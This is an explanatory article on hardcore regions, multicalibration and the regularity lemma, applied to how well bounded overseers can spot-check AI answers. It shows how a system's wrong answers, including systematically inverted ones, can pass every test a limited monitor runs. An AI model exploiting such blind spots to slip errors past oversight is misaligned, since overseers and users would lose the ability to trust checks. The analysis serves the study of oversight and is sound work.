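# Hardcore Regions: Questions on Which a Bounded Overseer's Judgement Carries No Signal

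## Bounded judges, predictors and tests

In computational complexity theory, a hardcore region is a set of inputs to a yes-or-no question on which no judge of a given limited power does noticeably better than a coin toss. Such regions exist whenever the question is somewhat hard for every judge of that power. The judges in the theory are small computations, but a person supervising an AI system that knows more than they do is also a judge of limited power, so the theory bears on AI supervision at least by analogy.

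An AI system answers ten thousand questions. An overseer, which may be a person, a panel or a weaker model, checks two hundred of the answers and finds nothing wrong. If the overseer could judge every answer correctly, the clean sample would be good evidence that fewer than about 1.5% of the other answers are wrong. But some of the questions may be beyond the overseer, and nobody has marked which ones, so it is unclear what the clean sample shows.

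Arrangements of this kind already exist. In October 2026 Utah began letting an AI from the company Nolla Health issue first-time acne prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample. A physician can usually tell whether an acne prescription is sensible. Mathematics is harder to judge. In the same month OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written, and in less than a day it withdrew three of them for errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A reader may have no useful opinion about one of the remaining manuscripts if it is outside their field.

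Checks stay partial partly because there is so much to check. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and argue that the volume of output threatens to overwhelm human review long before the work exceeds what experts can understand. Checks also stay partial because some work is hard to judge. The whole problem is called *scalable oversight*, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) frames it as whether a "bounded overseer" with far fewer resources can evaluate a more capable system, even without being able to reproduce that system's reasoning. More reviewers or a well-drawn sample can deal with volume but do little about difficulty, which is the subject of the theorems on hardcore regions.

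### Truth, predictor and judge class

The mathematical model simplifies each part of this picture. Questions become inputs x, drawn from a probability distribution. The truth is a function g that gives the correct answer for each input, 1 for yes and 0 for no. A predictor p gives each input a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the answer is 1. An AI system that answers only yes or no is a predictor that outputs only 0 or 1.

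Questions with fixed answers can still be given probabilities, because the pattern in the answers can be too complicated for a limited observer to see. A probability of 0.5 on such a question describes the observer's uncertainty. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point out that someone who predicts badly cannot tell whether nature is random or merely complex enough to look random to every function under consideration.

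The theory models the overseer as a class of functions, the judge class C. Each member c is a rule that takes an input and returns a verdict of 0 or 1. The theory uses a class because nobody knows exactly which rule a given overseer follows. A statement that holds for every member of C holds for the overseer's rule, provided that rule is in C.

The class C is limited by computation. In the standard case, it contains all small circuits. A circuit is a fixed network of elementary logical operations (and, or, not), and a small circuit has a cap on the number of steps it can take. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) mentions narrower classes, such as decision trees of bounded depth and rules that check whether a person has four particular attributes. A larger C represents a stronger overseer, so the claim "no judge in C can do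 this" becomes harder to satisfy.

### Tests, and three conditions on a predictor

A member of C can also serve as a test of a predictor. Here the rule c picks out some of the inputs, the ones with c(x) = 1, and the test measures whether the predictor's errors on those inputs cancel out. The formula is

E[c(x)(g(x) − p(x))]

where E stands for the average over inputs from the distribution. The term g(x) − p(x) is the predictor's error on x, and multiplying by c(x) keeps the errors on the selected inputs and sets the rest to zero. The predictor passes if the result lies between −ε and ε. The number ε is the tolerance, the largest average discrepancy that the test lets through.

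Suppose c selects 200 of 1,000 equally likely inputs. On those 200, the predictor gives the answer 1 an average probability of 0.7, but only 120 of them (0.6) have the answer 1. The average error on the selected inputs is therefore −0.1. They make up a fifth of all inputs, so the test's value is −0.02. The predictor passes the test at a tolerance of 0.05 but fails it at 0.01.

Kanade (2026) shows in *Agnostic Learning, Multicalibration, and Omniprediction* that if a predictor passes the test, its average error within a group is at most the tolerance ε divided by the group's share of all inputs. With ε = 0.01, a group that makes up half the inputs can have an average error of at most 0.02. For a group that makes up 1% of inputs, the bound is 1, so a predictor can pass and still be wrong about every question in the group.

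A predictor is *multiaccurate* for C if it passes the test for every c in C. For a rain forecaster, this means that if it rains on 30% of September days, the forecasts for those days average 0.3, and that the averages match in the same way for windy days, Mondays and every other set of days that a rule in C can pick out. Because the condition constrains only averages, the forecaster may still have given the dry days in September higher forecasts than the rainy ones.

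Calibration does not depend on C. It groups the inputs by the probability the predictor gave them. All the inputs with the same probability v form a *level set*, and a predictor is *calibrated* if a share v of each level set has the answer 1. For example, it rains on 60% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster predicts a 60% chance of rain. Gopalan and Hu note that calibration alone requires very little skill. A forecaster who predicts the yearly average frequency of rain every day is perfectly calibrated.

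*Multicalibration* combines the two. The predictor has to pass every test in C inside each level set:

|E[c(x)(g(x) − v) | p(x) = v]| ≤ ε, for every c in C and every value v that p takes.

Among days with a 60% forecast, it must rain on about 60% of the September days and about 60% of the windy days. The bar inside the brackets means that the average is taken only over that level set. The formula does not relax the requirement for small level sets, so a handful of inputs could violate it. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, therefore exempt level sets below a chosen size. A multicalibrated predictor is also multiaccurate, except for errors on the exempt level sets. If C contains only constant functions, which cannot pick out any particular kind of input, multicalibration reduces to calibration, as the definitions in *Agnostic Learning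 by Imitating* (2026) make explicit.

*Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026) traces calibration in forecasting at least as far back as Dawid's work in 1982. Multicalibration came from research on fair prediction, in a paper by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues published at a machine-learning conference in 2018. In one of their examples, the members of a community are, on average, unlikely to repay a loan, and a learning algorithm could give them all the same low probability of repayment. That prediction would be calibrated over the community, but a lender relying on it would turn away every member who would have repaid. Multicalibration prevents this only to the extent that some rule in C can identify those members.

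Complexity theorists had already found the weaker condition. In *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (2009), Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved a theorem about replacing a complicated function with a simple one that no test in a given class can distinguish from the original. Their condition has the same formula and tolerance as the one fairness researchers later called multiaccuracy. Casacuberta and colleagues pointed out the match and showed that the 2018 result on multicalibration strengthens the 2009 theorem. Trevisan and colleagues noted that a predictor can pass every test in C and still disagree with the truth on many inputs.

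### Judging alone and judging a proposed answer

The word "judge" covers two different jobs, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about oversight.

A judge working alone sees only the input x and must produce the answer. The natural score is the share of inputs on which c(x) = g(x), and flipping a coin scores one half on average.

A judge sees an input x and a proposed answer o, and has to say whether o is the true answer g(x) or comes from an imitation that says 1 with probability p(x) and 0 otherwise. The judge's score is the difference between how often it says "truth" when the answer is true and how often it says "truth" when the answer comes from the imitation. A score of zero means that the judge cannot tell them apart. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a medical board that audits a program for estimating five-year survival.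 The board receives patients' files with outcomes that are either what happened to the patients or random draws from the program's probabilities. The program does well if the board cannot tell which kind it has received.

This second job is the test from the previous section in another form. Let A(x, o) be 1 if the judge says "truth" on seeing the pair, and 0 otherwise. When the answer is true, the judge says "truth" with an average frequency of E[g(x)A(x, 1) + (1 − g(x))A(x, 0)]. For the imitation, p(x) takes the place of g(x). Subtracting one from the other leaves

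E[(A(x, 1) − A(x, 0))(g(x) − p(x))]

which is a test with A(x, 1) − A(x, 0) in the role of c(x). So a predictor that passes every such test produces answers that no such judge can tell from true ones. If the board also sees the program's probability for each patient, it can look inside the level sets, and Dwork and colleagues show that the matching condition is then multicalibration. They go on to consider boards that may query the program on patients of their own choosing, or read its code, and those boards are harder to satisfy.

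Casacuberta and colleagues give an example in which a judge in C can do no better than answer yes to every input, but can still tell an imitation from the true answers. Half the inputs carry a visible mark, and the answer to every marked input is yes. Of the unmarked inputs, three quarters have the answer yes, in a pattern that no judge in C can detect. Always answering yes is therefore the judge's best strategy, and it is right on seven eighths of the inputs. Suppose an imitation answers yes with probability 7/8 whether or not the input is marked. The judge can detect it because it sometimes answers no to a marked input, where the true answer is always yes. A test that selects the marked inputs distinguishes the imitation from the true answers with advantage 1/2 × (1 − 7/8) = 1/16.

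Conversely, a judge who knows every answer cannot tell the truth from an imitation that is always right. Predicting answers and detecting imitations are equivalent in one important case, when yes and no are equally common and the imitation is a fair coin. Casacuberta and colleagues explain this equivalence with a 1982 result of Andrew Yao's: a judge can guess the answer better than chance if and only if it can tell the true answer from a coin toss.

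### The spot check

A spot check takes a random sample of the inputs the system has answered. For each input x in the sample, the overseer forms a verdict c(x) and accepts the system's answer a(x) if c(x) = a(x). The acceptance rate estimates how often c(x) = a(x) over all the inputs the system has answered.

That quantity is a rate of agreement. On a yes-or-no question, the overseer and the system agree when both are right and when both are wrong. An overseer who errs on a tenth of the inputs will therefore accept only 90% of a flawless system's answers, but will accept every answer from a system that makes exactly the overseer's mistakes. A larger sample estimates the rate of agreement more precisely but does not correct the overseer's mistakes.

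The definition is stricter than most real reviewing. The overseer accepts or rejects a proposed answer, but the verdict depends on the question x alone, so any skill it shows must come from what the overseer can work out from the question. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that the overseer at deployment is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. That person has usually read the answer before forming a view. The physicians in Utah, for example, see what the AI has prescribed. Reading the prescription first might draw their attention to something they would have missed, or it might pull their verdict toward the AI's.

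The strict version makes the effect of a spot check easy to calculate. If the overseer accepts an answer when it matches the verdict c(x), then A(x, 1) − A(x, 0) equals 2c(x) − 1, which is 1 where the overseer says yes and −1 where the overseer says no. Suppose a system draws its answers from a predictor that is multiaccurate for C with tolerance ε, and C includes the rule that selects every input. Then the overseer's acceptance rate for that system differs by at most 3ε from its rate for a system that always gives the true answer. With a tolerance of 0.01, the gap is at most three percentage points, and a sample of two hundred answers would not reliably reveal it.

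## The hardcore lemma: inputs on which every bounded judge is guessing

A spot check gives a single rate of agreement, which doesn't show where the overseer's mistakes fall. An overseer who is right on 77% of questions might be about 77% reliable on every kind of question, or might be perfect on a little over half the questions and toss a coin on the rest. The hardcore lemma, which the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo proved in 1995, is relevant here because it guarantees that hardcore regions exist.

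### The lemma

A truth g is *δ-hard* for a class of judges if every judge in the class errs on at least a fraction δ of the inputs. With δ = 0.23, even the best judge is right on at most 77% of them.

The lemma involves two classes. One is the judge class C. The other is an enlarged class, whose members may consult up to q judges from C and combine the verdicts with a little further computation, for instance by taking a vote. In the form that Thomas Holenstein reached in 2005, the lemma is this:

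If g is δ-hard for the enlarged class, then there is a region of density 2δ where every judge in C is right on at most a 1/2 + γ fraction of its inputs.

The edge γ can be arbitrarily small, but a smaller γ requires a larger q, so g must be hard for larger combinations of judges. Impagliazzo's version gave a region half as large, of density δ.

The region can be a set of inputs or a weighting, which gives each input a weight between 0 and 1. The density of a weighting is its average weight. Inputs are drawn from the region in proportion to their weights, so one with weight 0.05 comes up a twentieth as often as one with weight 1. A weighting can usually be turned into a set by keeping each input with a probability equal to its weight, an argument that goes back to Impagliazzo's paper.

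The hardcore lemma gives one region on which all bounded judges are guessing at once. This is much stronger than finding a region for a single fallible judge, which is always possible. Kumar (2025), in *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma*, describes how to make a region for a single judge: take the inputs that the judge gets wrong, add an equal number that it gets right, and the judge scores exactly half on the result. But two overseers with different blind spots of this kind can correct each other's mistakes. Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues (2024), in *The sample complexity of smooth boosting*, note that different circuits may err on different inputs, and yet there is a fixed set on which the hardness is concentrated.

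A small example shows why the lemma's hypothesis has to cover combinations of judges. Take three judges, each wrong on a different tenth of the inputs. The truth is 0.1-hard for this class of three. But at most one judge is wrong on any input, so on any region their accuracies average at least two thirds, and at least one judge is right at least two thirds of the time. These judges therefore have no hardcore region. This doesn't contradict the lemma, because the majority vote of the three is never wrong and belongs to the enlarged class, so the truth is not hard for that class.

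The density 2δ is optimal. If a hardcore region covers a share d of the inputs, even a judge in C that is perfect outside it errs on about half the region, or d/2 of all inputs. So if some judge in C errs on only a share δ of the inputs, a hardcore region can cover at most about 2δ of them. For δ = 0.23 this limit is 46%, which Holenstein's theorem achieves.

### Building the region from a predictor

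Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan found an explicit formula for a hardcore region in 2009, and Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, improved it. Both start from a predictor p. In the newer construction p has to be calibrated, and it has to pass a weighted form of the tests that define multiaccuracy:

|E[c(x) (g(x) − p(x)) / max(p(x), 1 − p(x))]| ≤ ε, for every c in C.

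The divisor is 1 when the prediction is 0 or 1 and falls to 1/2 when the prediction is 0.5, so errors on the inputs about which the predictor is least sure count double. Any multicalibrated predictor meets both conditions, but they are weaker than multicalibration and cheaper to satisfy. The weight of an input in the region is then

|g(x) − p(x)| / max(p(x), 1 − p(x)).

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs. The predictor gives 600 of them probability 0.95, and 570 of these have the answer 1. It gives the other 400 probability 0.5, and 200 of these have the answer 1. The predictor is therefore calibrated. Suppose also that it passes the weighted tests, and that no judge in the enlarged class improves on the rule of answering 1 whenever p is at least 0.5. That rule errs on 30 inputs in the 0.95 group and 200 in the 0.5 group, 230 in all, so δ = 0.23.

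| Inputs | Number | Weight of each | Total weight | Total under the 2009 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.95, answer 0 | 30 | 1 | 30 | 28.5 |
| p = 0.95, answer 1 | 570 | 1/19 | 30 | 28.5 |
| p = 0.5, answer 0 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 100 |
| p = 0.5, answer 1 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | | 460 | 257 |

The region has a total weight of 460 out of 1,000 inputs, a fraction of 2δ. The 0.5 group contributes 400 and the 0.95 group contributes 60. We can turn this weighting into a set by keeping all 400 inputs in the 0.5 group, all 30 exceptions, and about 30 randomly chosen from the 570 ordinary inputs.

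Judges do well on the 0.95 group as a whole, because anyone who always answers yes there is right 95% of the time. But no judge in C can pick out the 30 exceptions, so the judges are reduced to guessing on the 60 inputs, which combine those exceptions with 30 ordinary inputs. A hardcore region can therefore include questions of a kind on which the overseer has an excellent record, provided that the record comes from knowing the usual answer.

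Calibration gives a lower bound on the size of the region. Within a level set with prediction v, the formula gives full weight to the inputs with the less common answer and reduces the weight on the rest until the two groups have equal total weight. The density within the level set is therefore twice the share of the less common answer, or 2 min(v, 1 − v). Averaged over all level sets, the density is 2E[min(p, 1 − p)]. E[min(p, 1 − p)] is also the error rate of the rule that answers yes whenever p is at least 0.5. This rule belongs to the enlarged class, so by hypothesis its error rate is at least δ, and the density is at least 2δ.

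The tests are responsible for the hardness. Because g is 0 or 1,

|g − p| (2g − 1) = g − p.

So the quantity in the weighted test is exactly the region's density times the correlation, on the region, between a judge's verdict and the truth. If every test comes out below ε, no judge's accuracy on the region exceeds one half by more than 3ε/(2 × density). The factor 3/2 allows for a slight imbalance between yes and no on the region. In the example, the density is 0.46, so a tolerance of ε = 0.003 keeps every judge in C below 51% accuracy on the region.

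The 2009 formula is |g − p|, without the divisor. Under ordinary multiaccuracy it also yields a hardcore region, but one of 257 inputs instead of 460. For a calibrated predictor, the region's density is E[2p(1 − p)], which always lies between E[min(p, 1 − p)] and twice that. The shortfall is largest when the predictions are concentrated at 0.5, where the 2009 formula counts each input at half weight. If the predictor had given all 1,000 inputs probability 0.95, the 2009 formula would have produced a region of 95 inputs, and the formula with the divisor a region of 100.

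### The lemma read backwards

Proofs of the lemma usually establish its contrapositive. Suppose that on every region of density 2δ, some judge in C, possibly a different one for each region, has an edge of at least γ. Then some combination of these judges errs on less than a δ fraction of all inputs.

This is *boosting*, a machine-learning technique that combines many predictors, each slightly better than chance, into one accurate predictor. Adam Klivans and Rocco Servedio pointed out the connection in 1999. In each round, a boosting algorithm gives more weight to the inputs that the current combination gets wrong, finds a predictor that beats chance on the reweighted inputs, and adds it to the combination. Some boosting algorithms put very large weights on a few hard examples. The hardcore lemma corresponds to *smooth* boosting, which limits each input to a fixed multiple of its normal weight.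 This is the same restriction as requiring the region to be large.

Feldman (2009), in *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting*, gives a version that is easy to follow. The algorithm keeps a score between −1 and 1 for each input, positive for yes and negative for no, and starts every score at zero. In each round it looks for a judge whose verdicts correlate with the gap between the truth and the current scores. If it finds one with edge γ, it moves every score by γ in the direction of that judge's verdict and limits the results to between −1 and 1. Each such update reduces the average squared gap by at least 3γ². That average starts at no more than 1, so there can be at most 1/(3γ²) updates. When no judge has such an edge, either the signs of the scores are accurate enough as answers, or the remaining gap defines a hardcore region.

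Run this way, the algorithm can end with twice the error it should have. Feldman removes the factor of two by having the algorithm occasionally check whether the *opposite* of its current verdicts correlates with the remaining gap. If it does, the scores are too confident, and the algorithm pulls them back. This step plays the same role as calibration in the explicit formula. Feldman also shows that constructions that reach Holenstein's density translate into boosting algorithms of this stronger kind, and that the boosting algorithm in turn yields hardcore regions of almost the best possible size.

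Another proof, by Noam Nisan, appeared in Impagliazzo's original paper and uses a game. One player chooses a judge, the other chooses a large region, and the score is the judge's accuracy on the region. Both players may randomise. By the min-max theorem, either some mixture of judges does well on every region, or some mixture of regions makes every judge do badly. A mixture of large regions is a weighting of the inputs, so it serves as the hardcore region.

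For any group of limited judges, then, either some way of pooling their verdicts brings the error below δ, or there is a region of density 2δ on which they are all guessing. The lemma rules out a case that might have seemed the most natural, in which the judges' errors are scattered so that each judge is fairly reliable everywhere, yet no combination of them does better.

### How many judges the lemma costs

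In Casacuberta and colleagues' 2026 construction, the enlarged class has to contain combinations of up to about 1/(γ²δ²) judges, ignoring a constant factor. This is because building the predictor takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds, with one judge per round, and the tolerance ε has to be about γδ.

With δ = 0.23 and γ = 0.1, this is about 1,900 judges. To conclude that each judge scores at most 60% on the region, we have to know that no combination of 1,900 such judges has an overall error below 23%. Lowering the ceiling to 51% (γ = 0.01) raises the number to about 190,000.

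Earlier proofs that reach the full density of 2δ could require far more judges. The same team counts about 1/(γ¹²δ⁶) for the derivation through multicalibration, which is about 7 × 10¹⁵ for δ = 0.23 and γ = 0.1. Klivans and Servedio needed only about log(1/δ)/γ², or around 150 with these numbers, but according to Casacuberta and colleagues their proof does not reach the full density. *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala, 2026) nevertheless states the lemma with both this smaller number of judges and density 2δ, crediting Impagliazzo and Holenstein. For Holenstein's proof, Kumar instead gives a loss that grows with the length of the input. The published accounts all contain the factor 1/γ², but they do not agree on the dependence on δ.

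No better proof can remove that factor. Luca Trevisan asked in 2010 whether one could. Chi-Jen Lu, Shi-Chun Tsai and Hsin-Lung Wu had shown that proofs of a certain common type cannot avoid the loss, and Blanc and colleagues showed that the lemma would be false without it. For any γ and any sufficiently large circuit size s, there is a function that every circuit of size s gets wrong on at least 1% of inputs. Yet on every region of constant density, some circuit of size about γ²s has an edge of γ in computing that function.

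The proof uses a simple idea about majorities. Let the input be k bits, for large k, and let the truth be whichever value most of the bits have. A judge who may read only half the bits is right on less than 80% of inputs. But in any region of constant density, some single bit agrees with the majority slightly more often than not, so a judge who reads only that bit has an edge on the order of 1/√k. With 10,000 bits the edge is about one percentage point. Blanc and colleagues extend this from bits read to circuit size by replacing each bit with the output of a separate function that is hard to compute.

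Kumar reached a similar result in 2025 by a much shorter argument. It takes a random function that depends only on the first few bits of the input. Counting circuits shows that, almost certainly, no circuit of size s comes close to computing this function. But any function, under any distribution of inputs, has a circuit of about γ² times the full size with edge γ. Together these two facts give the loss. Kumar's version holds even for regions that are not large, and for edges far smaller than the earlier proof could handle, though it requires s to be slightly larger than 1/γ². The best possible dependence on δ is still open.

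The loss limits what anyone can infer about an overseer. If a question is 0.23-hard for all judges up to a certain size, then judges smaller by a factor of roughly γ² are within γ of a coin toss on some region. That means a hundred times smaller for γ = 0.1 and ten thousand times smaller for γ = 0.01. It does not follow that judges of the original size are guessing on some region, since on the functions just described even judges much smaller than that retain an edge of γ on every large region. The stronger judges may still have a faint signal, which can be worth pooling if there are enough of them. In the majority example, 10,000 judges who each read a different bit and do barely better than chance recover the truth exactly by voting.

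### A region in every level set

Everything so far has assumed that the truth g is hard. Casacuberta and colleagues removed this assumption in work that appeared in 2023 and 2024. For any g, the level sets of a multicalibrated predictor for g divide the inputs into a number of pieces on the order of 1/ε, and a fairly small computation can tell which piece an input belongs to. Each piece that is not too small contains its own hardcore region. If b is the share of the less common answer within the piece, the region takes up a share 2b of the piece, and no judge in C has an edge above about ε/b on it.

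In the 1,000-input example, the 0.95 group has b = 0.05 and a local region of 60 inputs, while the 0.5 group has b = 0.5 and its region is the whole group. With ε = 0.001, a judge's edge is at most about 0.02 in the 0.95 group and 0.002 in the 0.5 group. The guarantee gets weaker as the answers in a piece become more lopsided, because there are fewer exceptions to average over.

The theorem needs no hardness assumption because the regions can be empty. If g is easy for the judges, the predictor can put all the yes inputs in one piece and all the no inputs in another, so b is zero everywhere and the regions are empty. If g is δ-hard for the enlarged class, the average of b must be at least δ, because a judge who works out which piece an input is in and gives that piece's more common answer has an error rate of exactly that average. The local regions together then have density at least 2δ,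 which is Holenstein's form of the original lemma.

To join the local regions, the 2024 paper proposes choosing a piece in proportion to its size and then drawing from that piece's region. In the example, this would select the 0.95 group 60% of the time, although its region weighs only 60 inputs. Each of the 30 exceptions would come up ten times as often as under the original distribution, and the combined region would have density 0.1 instead of 0.46. In 2026 Casacuberta and colleagues pointed out this gap and repaired it. Their repair adds the weights of the local regions, 60 and 400, and draws from the total, which is where their formula with the divisor comes from.

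Reingold, Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan had already given a hardcore lemma based on a partition in 2008, but identifying the pieces could take computation exponential in 1/ε, which made it useless for most purposes. Multicalibration reduces the computation to a polynomial by merging pieces as well as splitting them. Combining calibration with weighted tests takes less computation than multicalibration and is enough for the single global region, but it does not seem to be enough for a region in every level set.

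The local version is more detailed than the global one because it describes the regions that go with each level of confidence, including the high levels at which an overseer's record looks good. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses multicalibration to extend the hardcore lemma to truths that are numbers on a scale instead of yes or no. This matters for AI supervision because many real judgements, such as how good a piece of work is, fall on a scale.

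### Regions as noise, and more than two answers

The November 2026 paper on masking channels recasts the region as a way of adding noise. A *masking channel* leaves the inputs unchanged and flips some of the answers at random, with a probability that depends on the input, so that the answers look like coin tosses to every judge in C. Any hardcore region provides a masking channel that flips the answer to x with probability (1 − μ(x))/2, where μ(x) is the input's weight in the region.

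In the example, inputs with weight 1 keep their answers. The 570 ordinary inputs in the 0.95 group have weight 1/19, so the channel flips each of their answers with probability 9/19, about 47%, which is 270 flips on average. The group then has about 300 yes answers and 300 no answers, and no judge in C can find a pattern in them. The channel has altered 27% of all the answers, which equals 1/2 − δ.

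This gives a short proof that the truth is hard. Every judge scores about one half on the noisy answers, and the noise changed only 27% of them, so a judge can score at most 77% on the true answers. If some judge in C computed the truth perfectly, the channel would have to randomise every answer, and the same argument would give no useful bound. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the relation is an exact equality when hardness is measured by a suitable smooth penalty instead of an error count. The least noise that hides the truth from the judges determines how well a weighted combination of them can fit it. They also explain the factor of two between Impagliazzo's density and Holenstein's. Hinge loss, a standard penalty in machine learning that also penalises unconfident correct answers, is at least twice the error rate after suitable rounding, and the density of the best region equals the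 hinge loss.

The change of viewpoint is useful for questions with more than two possible answers, where the lemma does not carry over in the obvious way. A multiple-choice question can be very hard and still have essentially no region on which all the options look equally likely. For example, a judge who can always rule out one of four options but has no idea about the other three is wrong two times out of three, yet never finds all four equally likely.

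If a question with k possible answers is δ-hard for a suitable enlarged class, there is an alternative set of answers that differs from the truth on at least a kδ/(k − 1) share of the inputs, and no judge in C can tell the two sets apart. For k = 4 and δ = 0.23, the alternative is wrong on about 31% of questions. For k = 2, the share is 2δ, and reversing every answer in the hardcore region gives the alternative. In the example of 1,000 inputs, 460 of its answers are wrong.

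Gopalan and colleagues also show that a single *universal* channel is close to optimal across a broad family of measures of how badly a judge does, although each measure could in principle call for different noise. They build the channel from a predictor that is calibrated and passes weighted tests, the same ingredients as in the explicit formula for the region. So the region's location depends less on the choice of scoring rule than one might have feared.

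### Where the hardness comes from

The original lemma assumes moderate hardness for a larger class and derives extreme hardness on a region for a smaller class. Kumar's counting argument shows that almost every function of a given number of bits is hard for all circuits up to a large size. But it does not identify any particular hard function, and for most natural questions nobody has proved that small circuits must err on a sizeable share of inputs. Lu, Tsai and Wu had expected that proving the loss unavoidable would require such a result about a specific function. Blanc and colleagues' 2024 proof avoids this by showing that a suitable function exists without exhibiting one.

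Nobody has a theorem of this kind for questions such as whether a program contains a subtle flaw or whether a long argument is sound, and testing reviewers cannot fully replace one. If the best of fifty reviewers errs on 23% of a set of test questions, the hardness for that group is at most 0.23. It could be much lower for the combinations of reviewers that the lemma requires, as it was for the three judges whose majority vote was never wrong. The reviewers' failures are evidence only about those reviewers and the ways of pooling their answers that someone has tried.

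The local version partly avoids this difficulty because the size of its regions comes from a predictor instead of an unproved assumption. On questions whose answers are known, we can fit a predictor, check that it is calibrated, look for tests that it fails, and add up min(p, 1 − p) over the inputs. Twice the total estimates the size of the regions. The estimate may be too large if the search missed a test, because that test might split a level set and shrink its region. The estimate also applies only to questions like those in the sample. Since the weight of each input depends on g, an overseer who lacks the answers cannot use the formula to find which questions belong to the region, though some other sign might reveal them.

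## The regularity lemma: passing every test while differing from the truth

The hardcore regions described so far all came from a predictor that passes every test in C. The 2009 theorem of Trevisan and colleagues guarantees that every truth has a fairly simple predictor of this kind. Complexity theorists call this theorem the *regularity lemma*, after a 1975 theorem in which Endre Szemerédi showed that any large, dense network splits into a small number of parts between which the links look random.

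### The lemma and its algorithm

According to the lemma, for any truth g, input distribution, judge class C and tolerance ε > 0, there is a predictor p that passes every test in C at that tolerance. Computing p takes only about 1/ε² judges from C and a modest amount of arithmetic.

If p could be arbitrarily complex, passing would be trivial, since p = g passes with a discrepancy of zero. The lemma is useful because the complexity of p depends on C and ε but not on g. Even if no computer could ever work out g, some p only moderately more complex than the tests in C passes all of them.

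The proof is an algorithm:

1. Set p(x) = 1/2 for every input.
2. Look for a test c in C whose value, E[c(x)(g(x) − p(x))], lies outside the range −ε to ε. If there is none, stop.
3. If the value is positive, add ε to p(x) on every input that c selects. If it is negative, subtract ε instead.
4. Replace any p(x) above 1 with 1 and any below 0 with 0, then return to step 2.

If the algorithm stops, p passes every test by construction. To see that it must stop, follow the mean squared error, E[(g − p)²]. When step 3 adds ε, the error becomes

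E[(g − p − εc)²] = E[(g − p)²] − 2εE[c(g − p)] + ε²E[c²].

The test failed, so E[c(g − p)] is more than ε and the middle term lowers the error by more than 2ε². The last term adds back at most ε². Each step therefore lowers the error by more than ε², and the same calculation with the signs reversed covers subtraction. Clipping in step 4 never increases the error, because g lies between 0 and 1 and clipping moves p towards g. The error starts at 1/4, since p starts 1/2 away from every answer, and it cannot fall below zero, so there are at most 1/(4ε²) steps. That is 100 steps when ε = 0.05 and 2,500 when ε = 0.01.

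Most runs are much shorter. In the earlier example of 1,000 inputs, 95% of the answers were yes on one group of 600, and the answers on the other 400 were evenly split. Suppose that C contains a test selecting the 600 and that no judge can find any further pattern. With ε = 0.05, the test's value starts at 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27. Each step raises p on the 600 inputs by 0.05. After eight steps, p is 0.90 there and the test's value is 0.03, which is below ε, so the algorithm stops before p reaches 0.95. The mean squared error has fallen from 0.25 to 0.13.

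Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, give essentially this proof, except that they also round p to a fixed precision at every step, which raises the limit to 1/(3ε²). Trevisan and colleagues used a scale from −1 to 1 and got a limit of 1/ε², which is 1/(4ε²) after rescaling. They also gave a proof based on a game, like Nisan's proof of the hardcore lemma. One player picks a simple predictor and the other picks a test. Either some mixture of simple predictors passes every test, or some mixture of tests distinguishes every simple predictor from the truth. The second is impossible because, for any fixed mixture of tests, we can group the inputs by the score the mixture gives them and predict the average answer in each group. That predictor is simple, and the mixture cannot distinguish it from the truth. This proof uses more judges, on the order of 1/ε⁴.

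The lemma guarantees that the imitation exists, but an overseer may be unable to find it. Evaluating a test requires the true answers, at least on a sample, so an overseer who lacks them cannot run the algorithm. Step 2 also requires searching C. Casacuberta and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that learning p from examples may be infeasible even when g is easy to compute.

### Imitations smaller than their judges

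The algorithm produces a predictor somewhat larger than the judges it fools. Trevisan and colleagues showed that, in general, the predictor cannot be noticeably smaller than the judges. For any size s, some truths cannot be predicted much better than chance by any circuit of size s, although a moderately larger circuit computes them exactly. If C includes that larger circuit, the circuit distinguishes every predictor of size s from the truth by a wide margin.

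Dwork and Tankala show that a judge is not safe just because it is bigger than the system it is judging. In the counterexample, the truth depends on the size s. If we fix the truth first, there is always some size s at which a predictor of size s passes, with a tolerance of 0.1, every test of size up to s¹⁰⁰. The proof runs the same algorithm but enlarges the class of tests at each step as the predictor grows. The squared error still falls at every step, so the algorithm still ends within 1/(3ε²) steps. They call the resulting predictor a *supersimulator*. The guarantee is theoretical, because the only general limit on s, for inputs of n bits, is n raised to the power 10³⁰⁰.

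### The residue

The *residue* r(x) = g(x) − p(x) is the difference between the truth g and a predictor p that passes every test. The lemma splits any truth into a part that is simple relative to C and a residue that has almost no correlation with any judge. As Trevisan and colleagues put it, no test can distinguish the inputs on which p is too high from those on which it is too low.

The residue can be large. Suppose someone fixes the answer to each of a million yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. For any given test, the chance that the constant predictor p = 1/2 fails it at ε = 0.05 is less than 10⁻²¹⁷⁰. Even if C contained 10²⁰⁰⁰ tests, p = 1/2 would almost certainly pass them all. The algorithm would stop before its first step, with a residue of +1/2 or −1/2 on every question.

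A predictor that always outputs 1/2 describes a system that answers by tossing a coin. To the judges in C, this system looks the same as one that has the list and answers every question correctly. A third system could have the list and give the opposite of every correct answer. Its residue is +1 or −1 on every question, and its test values are only twice the coin-tosser's, so it passes at twice the tolerance. In a spot check, any overseer in C would accept about half of each system's answers.

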